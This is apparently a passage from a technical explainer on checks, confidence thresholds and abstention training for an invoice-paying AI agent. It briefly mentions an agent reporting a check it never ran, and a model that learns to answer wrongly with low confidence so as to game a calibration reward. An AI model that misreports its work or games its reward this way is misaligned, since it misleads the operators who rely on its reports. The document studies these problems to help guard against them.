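The first factor is the probability that work which passed is correct, and more attempts don't change it. The second is the probability that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being correct and the agent uses the check from the invoice example, it succeeds 29% of the time with one attempt and 61% with four, but its success rate can't exceed 68% however many attempts it makes. Reducing the false-pass rate from 20% to 2% would raise this limit to 95%.

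The formula takes p as fixed for a given task, so using an average p across easy and hard tasks can mislead. On a set of 128 maths problems, Llama-3-8B, an older model, got 27% of its attempts right. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

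More checks can also be a waste. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight model judges to compare one verdict with the majority of nine, choosing a judge at random for each verdict. On MATH-500, the majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers, up from 93.1% with one verdict, but also 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7%. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly confirmed the mistake. On graduate science questions, using nine verdicts instead of one raised success by 1.2 points with four attempts and by 4.8 points with 64.

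Since no fixed division worked everywhere, Iyengar recommends a pilot on tasks with known answers. Plans based on pilots came within 0.8 points of the best division in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. When the agent had only one attempt at a software repair, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some rejected patches were correct. That result counts a rejection as a failure, which suits a benchmark better than the invoice office.

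### A procedure for the invoice agent

The harness should first recalculate the total, search past payments and compare the bank account with the supplier's record, because these deterministic checks take little compute. It should also keep its own log of them, since an agent may report a check that it never ran. If the search finds that the same bill has already been paid, the agent should leave the invoice unpaid. Only invoices that pass these checks and remain below the threshold need review by a model, preferably a different one that marks each requirement separately. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) used a similar order for maths. Fixed rules removed invalid steps, and most calls to a compute-intensive checker then went to the uncertain steps that remained. This method made 44% fewer of those calls than the methods it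 was compared with, and it was more accurate.

The agent should stop checking when another check would cost more than it is worth. The next table shows what another check is worth for an invoice that starts at 0.90, assuming every check has the rates used above and the checks' errors are independent.

| Checks passed so far | Confidence | Value of one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | $1.61 |
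| 1 | 0.978 | $1.62 |
| 2 | 0.995 | $0.27 |
| 3 | 0.999 | $0 |

A fourth check is worth nothing because the agent would pay the invoice even if it failed that check. If the checks share blind spots, extra checks lose their value sooner, so in practice one or two checks of different kinds will usually be enough.

After a failure, the agent should ask the clerk rather than rerun the check in the hope of a pass. One failure lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.18, and raising it back above 0.96 would take three independent passes. Passes from rerunning the same check would count for less.

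All of this depends on the false-pass rate, which can only be measured on wrong invoices. An agent with a 1% error rate makes only about four errors in 400 payments. Sethi ran into this problem in a test on 60 maths answers, of which only four were wrong. Even a checker that fixed all four could not have shown a statistically significant improvement, because that required six corrections. The company should therefore collect past mistakes and add realistic planted ones. If 4 of 20 wrong invoices pass, the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%, so the check might be worthless. If 20 of 100 pass, the range is about 13% to 29%, and the check is worth running anywhere in that range.

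The company should measure the rate again whenever it changes the model, the effort level or the instructions, and when a new kind of invoice arrives. An existing check can work less well on a better model's output. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using stricter tests to find wrong programs that the original tests had passed. The false-pass rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. For an invoice at 0.90, a check that passes 98% of correct payments would be worth $3.38 with a false-pass rate of 1.5% and 55 cents with a rate of 31%. If the check gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the company may be able to correct for a new model by adjusting the pass mark. With a fixed mark, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more wrong answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one. That number fell to 9 when Iyengar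 reset the mark so that 90% of each answering model's correct answers passed.

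## Abstaining when confidence is below a threshold

After its checks, the invoice agent still needs enough confidence to pay. An operator can leave that decision to a rule outside the model. The model proposes a payment, separate software gives the proposal a confidence score, and the harness pays only if the score reaches a threshold. Researchers call this selective prediction. It applies Chow's rule for rejecting doubtful inputs to a finished model, which never has to see the threshold. (Developers can also train a model to apply a threshold itself.)

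### Risk against coverage

The table shows how the threshold affects coverage and risk on the company's typical day, assuming the agent is calibrated.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Wrong payments | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 70% | 7 | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 76% | 10 | 1.3% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 24 | 2.7% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 54 | 5.4% |

A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. With a useful score, risk stays low until coverage is high. If the score were unrelated to correctness, risk would be about 5.4% at any coverage, and a stricter threshold would only leave more invoices unpaid.

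Sethi points out that withholding answers can't increase the number of correct ones. At a threshold of 0.95, the agent avoids 44 wrong payments but also holds back 196 correct ones.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) measured coverage for several small, older models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. They set each threshold on half the questions and tested it on the other half.

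| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Coverage at a 5% risk limit | At 10% | At 15% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 86.5% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 60.8% | 77.0% | 87.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 13.2% | 46.8% | 64.6% |

Qwen could answer two-thirds of the questions while keeping its errors to 5%. Vicuna could answer almost none, and the method found no acceptable threshold for it in 86 of 100 random splits of the data.

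The curve depends only on how the score ranks the answers. If software halved every confidence figure, the operator could halve the threshold and accept the same invoices. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Recalibration may therefore help less than it appears to. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured the share of questions in African languages that models could answer without exceeding their English error rate. Rescaling confidence separately for each language made it more accurate as a probability but left that share unchanged, because the answers were still ranked in the same order by confidence. Accurate probabilities still matter if the company wants to use the 0.96 threshold it calculated from its prices.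 Otherwise, it can treat confidence as a score and find the right threshold from past results.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest confidence score is a percentage the model gives when asked. This works with any model and uses only a few tokens, but the figures are often too high. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on forecasting events from a prediction market. When the models gave at least 90% confidence, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. Training can make stated confidence more accurate, but *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a badly designed reward can lead a model to answer wrongly and state low confidence. This is because a wrong answer with low confidence also counts as good calibration.

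Software can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model gives to the word "true". *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) traces this score, called P(True), to work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. The score can take any value from 0 to 1, whereas the percentages models state tend to cluster at round numbers. But many commercial services don't provide token probabilities, and a model that holds a false belief may give a high probability to an answer based on it.

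Software can measure agreement among repeated answers without access to the model's probabilities. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" count as one answer. A model that repeats the same mistake still gets a high confidence score, as Ding's experiments on repeated questions showed. The score is also coarse. With five readings of an invoice, agreement can be 80% or 100% but nothing in between, so the software cannot rank the invoices on which all five agree.

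A probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. It can give a score before the model has written anything. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's program would pass its tests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 on new tasks, compared with 0.657 using prompt length alone.

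Probes may not carry over to other settings or kinds of task. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a simple probe on gpt-oss-20b reached only 0.64 when the model reasoned at high effort, though a small neural network reached 0.76. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) calculated a similar score from fifty labelled questions for models with up to eight billion parameters. It reached 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability of the answer's words. A score fitted to ordinary factual questions failed on questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper has also appeared under the more cautious title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. Operators that rent a model over the internet usually can't use these methods because they can't read its activations.

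Yang and colleagues compared several confidence scores for Qwen3-4B on maths questions, using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the questions the model can solve and those it can't. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78, semantic entropy 0.75 and the lowest token probability in a single answer 0.76. Untrained methods that looked only at the question scored at most 0.57. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.80 when judging beforehand whether it could solve a question, using about 151 tokens. The invoice agent has to produce a proposal anyway, so a score based on the proposal seems the better choice.

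### How well models judge their own ability

On short questions, the best models estimate fairly well whether their answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and result, so lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a correct one scores 0.01. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875.

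Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the guessing strategy, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. More reasoning helped only up to a point. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at its standard setting, but scored 0.121 at high effort.

Long tasks are harder to judge. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), models attempted 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent using the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after reading the finished repair. It could read the code but not run the tests.

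| Model | Average estimate after the repair | Actual success | AUROC before the repair | AUROC after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the repair didn't help any of the three, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. With an AUROC this close to 0.5, a threshold would reject good repairs almost as often as bad ones.

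Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, so simply rescaling the original estimates would have corrected them better and more cheaply. For the other two models, estimates fell further on bad repairs, which makes it easier for a threshold to separate them from good ones, but the sample was again too small to be sure.

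Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was extremely overconfident, but that its estimates were useful for ranking problems. They asked it to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its estimates ranked the problems with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. The list contained only problems the model was optimistic about, so the gap between its estimates and its results is probably larger than it would be on problems chosen by somebody else.

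Models seem to be worse at estimating their chance of success than at acting on those estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models contracts for coding tasks that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models mostly accepted the contracts that their own estimates favoured, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many. An operator can correct for this without changing the model, by applying an outside rule with a higher threshold.

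These studies mostly cover models that newer ones have replaced. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model had the lowest hallucination rate in a November test of factual questions, among models that answered at least 45% correctly. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that a model reporting 96% confidence will be right 96% of the time on the company's own invoices. It can check by comparing the model's confidence scores with known results.

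### Choosing a threshold from past results

To set a threshold that meets a risk limit, the company can follow these steps.

1. Collect a random sample of recent invoices whose correct handling is known. Keep the model, prompt and effort level fixed from here on.
2. Run the agent on them without making payments, and record each proposal's score and whether it was right.
3. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
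4. For each threshold, count the accepted proposals and the errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true risk.
5. Choose the threshold that accepts the most invoices while keeping the bound within the limit. If none does, don't let the agent pay unaided on the strength of this score.

The upper bound is necessary because a sample may contain fewer errors than usual by luck. If n proposals pass the threshold and k of them are wrong, the one-sided 95% bound is the risk b at which k or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

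Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to k.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. Statisticians call the result the Clopper–Pearson bound, and spreadsheets can calculate it.

Suppose the company wants to show that risk is at most 4%, which is the highest risk a calibrated agent could have with a threshold of 0.96. Of 400 past invoices, 300 pass the candidate threshold and six of those are wrong. The observed risk is 2% and the upper bound is about 3.9%, so the threshold qualifies. With seven errors, the observed risk is 2.3%, but the upper bound is about 4.3%, so the threshold fails.

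Showing that an agent meets a stricter limit takes far more data. An agent with an error rate of about 1.3% would need roughly 1,100 accepted invoices, with no more than 14 errors, to show that its risk is within the 2% in the company's budget. Even an agent that made no errors would need 74 accepted invoices to show that it meets the 4% limit.

This procedure limits only the average risk, so easy invoices can keep the average low while other payments lose money. The company should therefore also check the error rate among invoices just above its threshold.

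### The cost of trying many thresholds

A 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the company calculates a bound for each of ten thresholds and picks the most convenient, the chance that at least one bound is too low could in principle reach 50%. It will usually be less because the thresholds accept many of the same invoices.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of thresholds. With ten candidates, each bound can be too low at most 0.5% of the time. For a threshold that accepts 300 invoices, the most errors that still meet the 4% limit then falls from six to three.

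*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) reduces this penalty by using binary search instead of testing every score. The method sorts the labelled cases by score, tests the middle score as a threshold, and continues in the stricter or looser half depending on the result. With 1,000 cases, this takes ten tests, so it divides the permitted chance of failure by ten instead of by 1,000.

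Another solution is to order the thresholds in advance, usually from strict to loose, test each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. This method can approve a threshold whose true risk is too high only if it passes the first such threshold in the order, which happens at most 5% of the time. The company should start with a threshold that accepts enough invoices to have a chance of passing.

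If every threshold is tested with the full allowance, testing has to stop at the first failure. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a fixed list of thresholds, with the allowance divided among them. Their published algorithm instead gives every observed score the full allowance and continues after failures, so the proof doesn't cover it. In the 14 splits where the algorithm found a threshold for Vicuna-13B at the 5% limit, the error rate on the test questions averaged 5.5%.

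### What the guarantees promise

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method gives an upper bound on the true risk among accepted cases, and the bound holds with a probability the operator chooses. This guarantee assumes that the labelled cases are independent random draws from the same population as future cases, and that the model stays fixed. The confidence score doesn't have to be calibrated or even good, because a poor score reduces coverage but doesn't invalidate the bound. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they set a 1% limit on risk and a failure probability of 0.1%. The method accepted 78.6% of new photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong.

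Dong and Shinnou give nearly the same guarantee for language models. With the chosen probability, their method either returns no threshold or returns one that keeps the true error rate among accepted answers within the limit. They assume the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the probabilities. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of bound to the confidence percentages that models state.

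Standard conformal prediction, which some robots use to decide when to ask for help, returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%, if old and new cases are exchangeable. An agent might act only when the set contains a single answer, but the 90% rate isn't guaranteed for those cases alone. If half the sets contain one answer and all the misses fall in that half, 20% of the agent's actions will be wrong. Related methods called conformal risk control limit other kinds of average loss, and an operator has to check whether that average covers all cases or only the ones the agent acts on.

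Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Certify or Refuse* that a system can satisfy a risk guarantee by abstaining on nearly everything, and they add a minimum coverage that the method must also establish. None of these guarantees applies to a particular payment or week. With a true risk of exactly 4%, the company would expect 12 errors in 300 payments and could easily see 15.

### When the work changes

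All of these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the labelled ones. Suppose the invoice agent's true risk is 2%, and the company buys a foreign business. The agent makes errors on 10% of the foreign invoices above the same threshold. Once these invoices make up more than a quarter of unaided payments, total risk exceeds 4%, even though the threshold, the model and the original calculation haven't changed.

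*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured such failures on CLINC, a set of requests to a virtual assistant that includes some it cannot handle. Requests it cannot handle made up 6.25% of the data used to set the threshold. When their share rose to 30%, only 75.3% of accepted answers were right. Weighting each kind of request correctly for the new mix raised this to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains that this repair requires the operator to know how much more common each kind of case has become, and that a kind that was rare in the labelled data needs a large weight, which makes the bound depend on very few examples.

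Reweighting doesn't help when the invoices look the same but the right answers have changed, as when a supplier starts charging for delivery without notice. In the *Available Guardrails* experiments, a 5% change of this sort required new labels and roughly halved coverage. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system abstained on everything. Monitoring was also slow, detecting only 11.3% of 2.5% changes within 2,000 checks. The invoice company's audit of 20 payments a day would also be slow to reveal a change. If risk rose to 5%, the audit would find about one error a day, while the agent made 38 wrong payments out of 760.

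A threshold can stay within its limit even after it loses its guarantee. *CARE* (2026) took thresholds meant to keep omissions from medical summaries within 15% and applied them to a different set of records. The thresholds had left a wide margin on the original data, so omissions stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached only 15.5% in the other. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds chosen on one set of long factual answers also kept risk close to the target on another, though with a worse trade-off between risk and coverage. An operator can't tell in advance which changes will turn out this well.

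A cautious method may return no threshold. This happened when Liu and colleagues tried to transfer a question-answering system from SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia articles, to NewsQA, which uses news stories. Their method could not show that any threshold met both the risk limit and the minimum coverage. The invoice company can likewise send invoices from the new business to the clerk until it has enough labelled results to set a separate threshold for them. At a 4% limit, it needs at least 74 labelled results that pass the threshold, and more if any of them are wrong.

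## Training a model to apply the threshold it is given

Applying a threshold outside the model requires a confidence score for every proposal and a set of labelled results. A simpler option is to write "pay only if you are more than 96% sure" in the agent's instructions and let the model decide. The company could then change the threshold by editing that sentence, but this works only if the model follows the instruction.

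### Stating the scoring rule

Ordinary tests score a correct answer as 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", as 0, so a model has no reason to abstain. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, which is more than abstaining does. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where even a wild guess might score a point that a blank can't.

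Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed popular benchmarks in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) and found that the vast majority grade this way. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the grading encourages guessing throughout development. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it abstains more often.

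Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and an abstention scores t, a number between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, it scores p on average by answering and t by abstaining, so it should answer when p is above t. This is equivalent to penalising errors, because subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

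| Outcome | Score | Minus t | Divided by 1 − t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 − t | 1 |
| Abstain | t | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | −t | −t/(1 − t) |

Neither step changes which choice has the higher average reward. A reward of 0.75 for abstaining therefore gives the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for errors. At the invoice company's threshold of 0.94, the penalty is 15.7, which is $94 divided by $6.

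Kalai and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer the SimpleQA questions twice and abstain if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced correct answers, so it would hurt a model in a ranking by accuracy. If errors carry a stated penalty, the same change can improve the model's score.

### Abstention and compliance

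A model that abstains more after being given a confidence threshold may simply be reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, designed tests to distinguish this reaction from compliance with the threshold. To comply and benefit from it, a model must have the option to abstain, compare the threshold with a probability of being correct, and have a usable estimate of that probability.

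Moon tested 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from four open models with three to eight billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. For each model, Moon tested one checkpoint saved after training on example answers, one saved after training on preferences between answers, and the released version. The prompts stated the scoring rule, and some also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the checkpoints abstained, on average, on 500 factual questions.

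| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have raised abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it.

With the line, abstention was already so high that raising t could add little. But raising t didn't increase abstention without the line either, even though it had plenty of room to rise. Moon also tested eight other models, including two with 32 billion parameters. In four of them, abstention with the line was between 38% and 66%, and raising t added at most 3.4 percentage points.

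Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model misapplies the threshold if it withholds an answer at one threshold but gives it at a higher one, unless its confidence in the answer has changed. Without the line, this happened on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the checkpoint. Some of these reversals may be noise, or the stated threshold may have changed the model's confidence.

With the line, there were few reversals. The steady abstention could even be compliance, if the model was less than 50% confident in nearly every answer. Such low confidence would have been a mistake, because with a calibrated confidence score the average checkpoint could have answered 46% of the questions at t = 0.5 and got 71% of those right.

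The wording of the rule mattered more than the number in it. At t = 0.75, the abstention rate was 35% with one paraphrase and 10% with another. It was 55% when the prompt allowed abstention without mentioning a threshold.

To test whether poor confidence estimates were the cause, Moon supplied the probability. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct (for example, 70%) and the scoring rule, and asked whether to answer or abstain. At 70%, a model that followed the rule would answer when the threshold t was 0.5 and abstain when it was 0.9. The checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). They applied the rule somewhat better, averaging 0.18, when the prompt left out the question and answer.

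One weakness of this test is that Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own confidence about as much weight as the stated probability. A good score also didn't guarantee that a model would apply the threshold to its own answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but raising t increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

Moon's evidence on how well the checkpoints used their own confidence is weaker. On average, the checkpoints withheld more correct answers than they would have if they had answered the same share of questions, chosen by highest P(True), but the result depended on the checkpoint and on how Moon graded the replies. At t = 0.75, without the added line, all 12 checkpoints scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question.

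### Larger models and stated stakes

Larger models respond more to the threshold they are given, but rarely by the right amount. Moon notes that the four models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more as the threshold t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still did worse than if they had always abstained.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* measures how far GPT-4o departed from the rule. The experimenters first recorded the model's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with stated thresholds from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold. According to the formula they fitted, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated threshold was about

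1.80 × confidence − 97.6, with both in percent.

At 80% confidence, the formula gives a threshold of 46%. A compliant model would always answer in that case, but GPT-4o abstained half the time. Even at 100% confidence, the formula gives only 82%. If the formula holds at confidence that high, an invoice agent built on GPT-4o and told to use a threshold of 96% would usually leave unpaid even the invoices it was most confident about.

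An operator could compensate by stating a lower number, but would have to work out the correction for each model. The multiplier was 1.05 for a DeepSeek model and 0.66 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80%, so the experimenters tried 20 paraphrases of it and used the one that worked best.

Stated penalties have had less effect. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100, which should move the threshold from 9% to 99%, but the abstention rates of the models tested barely changed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found similar results in 11 leading models, which typically abstained on less than 1% of questions even when the penalty was 100 points.

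Wang and colleagues then applied the rule outside the models, using the confidence the models had stated. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models they report. Adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten still scored below the zero they would have earned by abstaining on every question, because their stated confidence was too high.

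*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 mini responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering had the higher expected score only above 70% confidence. After each abstention, the experimenters made the model guess, which showed that it had withheld 48% of its wrong answers. Raising the penalty to 100 points should have moved the threshold above 99%, but the share barely changed, at 47%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points increased the share only to 78%, although abstaining then always scored more than answering.

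Asking for a confidence figure also mattered. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from their full prompt, coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and the model withheld many more correct answers. The models in all these tests date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may comply better, but an operator would have to test that.

### Confidence as a cause of abstention

Confidence may still affect the decision even when a model complies poorly with the threshold. The researchers who tested GPT-4o also changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B directly. They recorded its activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions and took the difference between the two averages. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked through 500 other questions.

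Gemma normally abstained on 28% of questions. It abstained on 66.5% when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. Because the experimenters made the change themselves, the result is evidence of causation, not just correlation. They attributed about 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

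Gemma's abstention is therefore already linked to its confidence, and training might teach such a model to adjust the threshold when the prompt changes. But its confidence only modestly predicted whether an answer was right, so it would still have made many errors even if it had followed a threshold exactly.

### Examples, rewards and stated penalties

In the simplest training method, developers run the model on questions with known answers, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know", and train it to imitate the result. R-Tuning is a well-known version. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labels take a lot of resources to produce and apply only to the version of the model that produced them. The examples also contain no threshold for an operator to change.

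Reinforcement learning can use the scoring rule as the reward. TruthRL gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering is worthwhile when the model has a more than 50% chance of being correct. Changing the reward for abstaining should move that threshold. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with three rewards and measured what share of the questions it answered in three sets of factual questions.

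| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 79.1% | 50.1% | 20.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 78.1% | 50.5% | 20.1% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 19.0% |

Across three models and three question sets, coverage varied by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations.

Mohamadi and colleagues got a wider range by changing the penalty for errors and training a separate model for each value. On hard competition maths, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 increased abstention from almost nothing to 34% and cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems. The effect wasn't always gradual. On logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything.

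They also trained a single model on all five penalties, choosing 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. This model abstained more as the penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 for the separate models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise in the reward during training.

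Moon tried to teach the rule with examples instead. OLMo 3 was trained on 2,276 trivia questions, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 in the prompt, to answer only if a recalibrated confidence score exceeded the threshold. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5, but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it hadn't seen. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that share to at least 93%. An agent's prompt changes with every document it reads, so this fragility could be dangerous.

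Training at four thresholds helped. The model's coverage then fell from 64% at a threshold of 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it beat constant abstention at two thresholds it hadn't seen. But its decisions still failed the test Moon had set in advance for agreement with the training rule, and the same added sentence again made it answer 93% of the questions. Results were more encouraging with another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which beat constant abstention at 0.75 after training at only two thresholds, though Moon ran this experiment only once.

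### How training can end in constant abstention

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a sensible penalty can lead a model to stop answering. Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. With a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer, the threshold is 0.82. Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones.

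Early in training, the model may not distinguish well between hard and easy questions. An update that makes it less likely to answer hard questions then makes it less likely to answer easy ones too. The push against answering hard questions is more than seven times as strong as the push towards answering easy ones, so coverage falls on both.

Once the model has nearly stopped answering, it gets almost no rewards that could correct the mistake. If it answers with probability P, the effect of the reward on that probability is proportional to P(1 − P), which approaches zero as P does. Developers usually also penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but the usual form of that penalty contains the same factor, so its ability to bring the answers back also weakens. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from about −1.5 towards zero, so the training graph appears to show progress.

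Che and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 questions from the easier group, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control run that removed only the harder group's rewards, the median stayed at 1.000. A seven-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, but started again after more than 6,000 steps.

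A common training method can also change the threshold, because it subtracts the average reward for a question from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose one of eight attempts gives a wrong answer, with a reward of −4.5, and the other seven abstain. The wrong answer's adjusted reward is −2.65, and it would be the same if the penalty were 1 instead of 4.5. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. When answers are this rare, a wrong answer is penalized as much as a correct one is rewarded, so training encourages any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right, whatever threshold the developer intended.

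Che and colleagues see no conflict with TruthRL, which reduced errors without constant abstention. TruthRL's penalty is already 1, so the adjustment doesn't change the threshold, and its training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining.

The final abstention rate can also depend on how quickly the model improves. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model started with 70% of its answers to school maths problems correct. When the penalty made answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy, the model passed that level within 40 steps and kept answering. When the threshold was 90%, its accuracy on the questions it answered reached only 77% to 80%, so abstaining remained the better choice.

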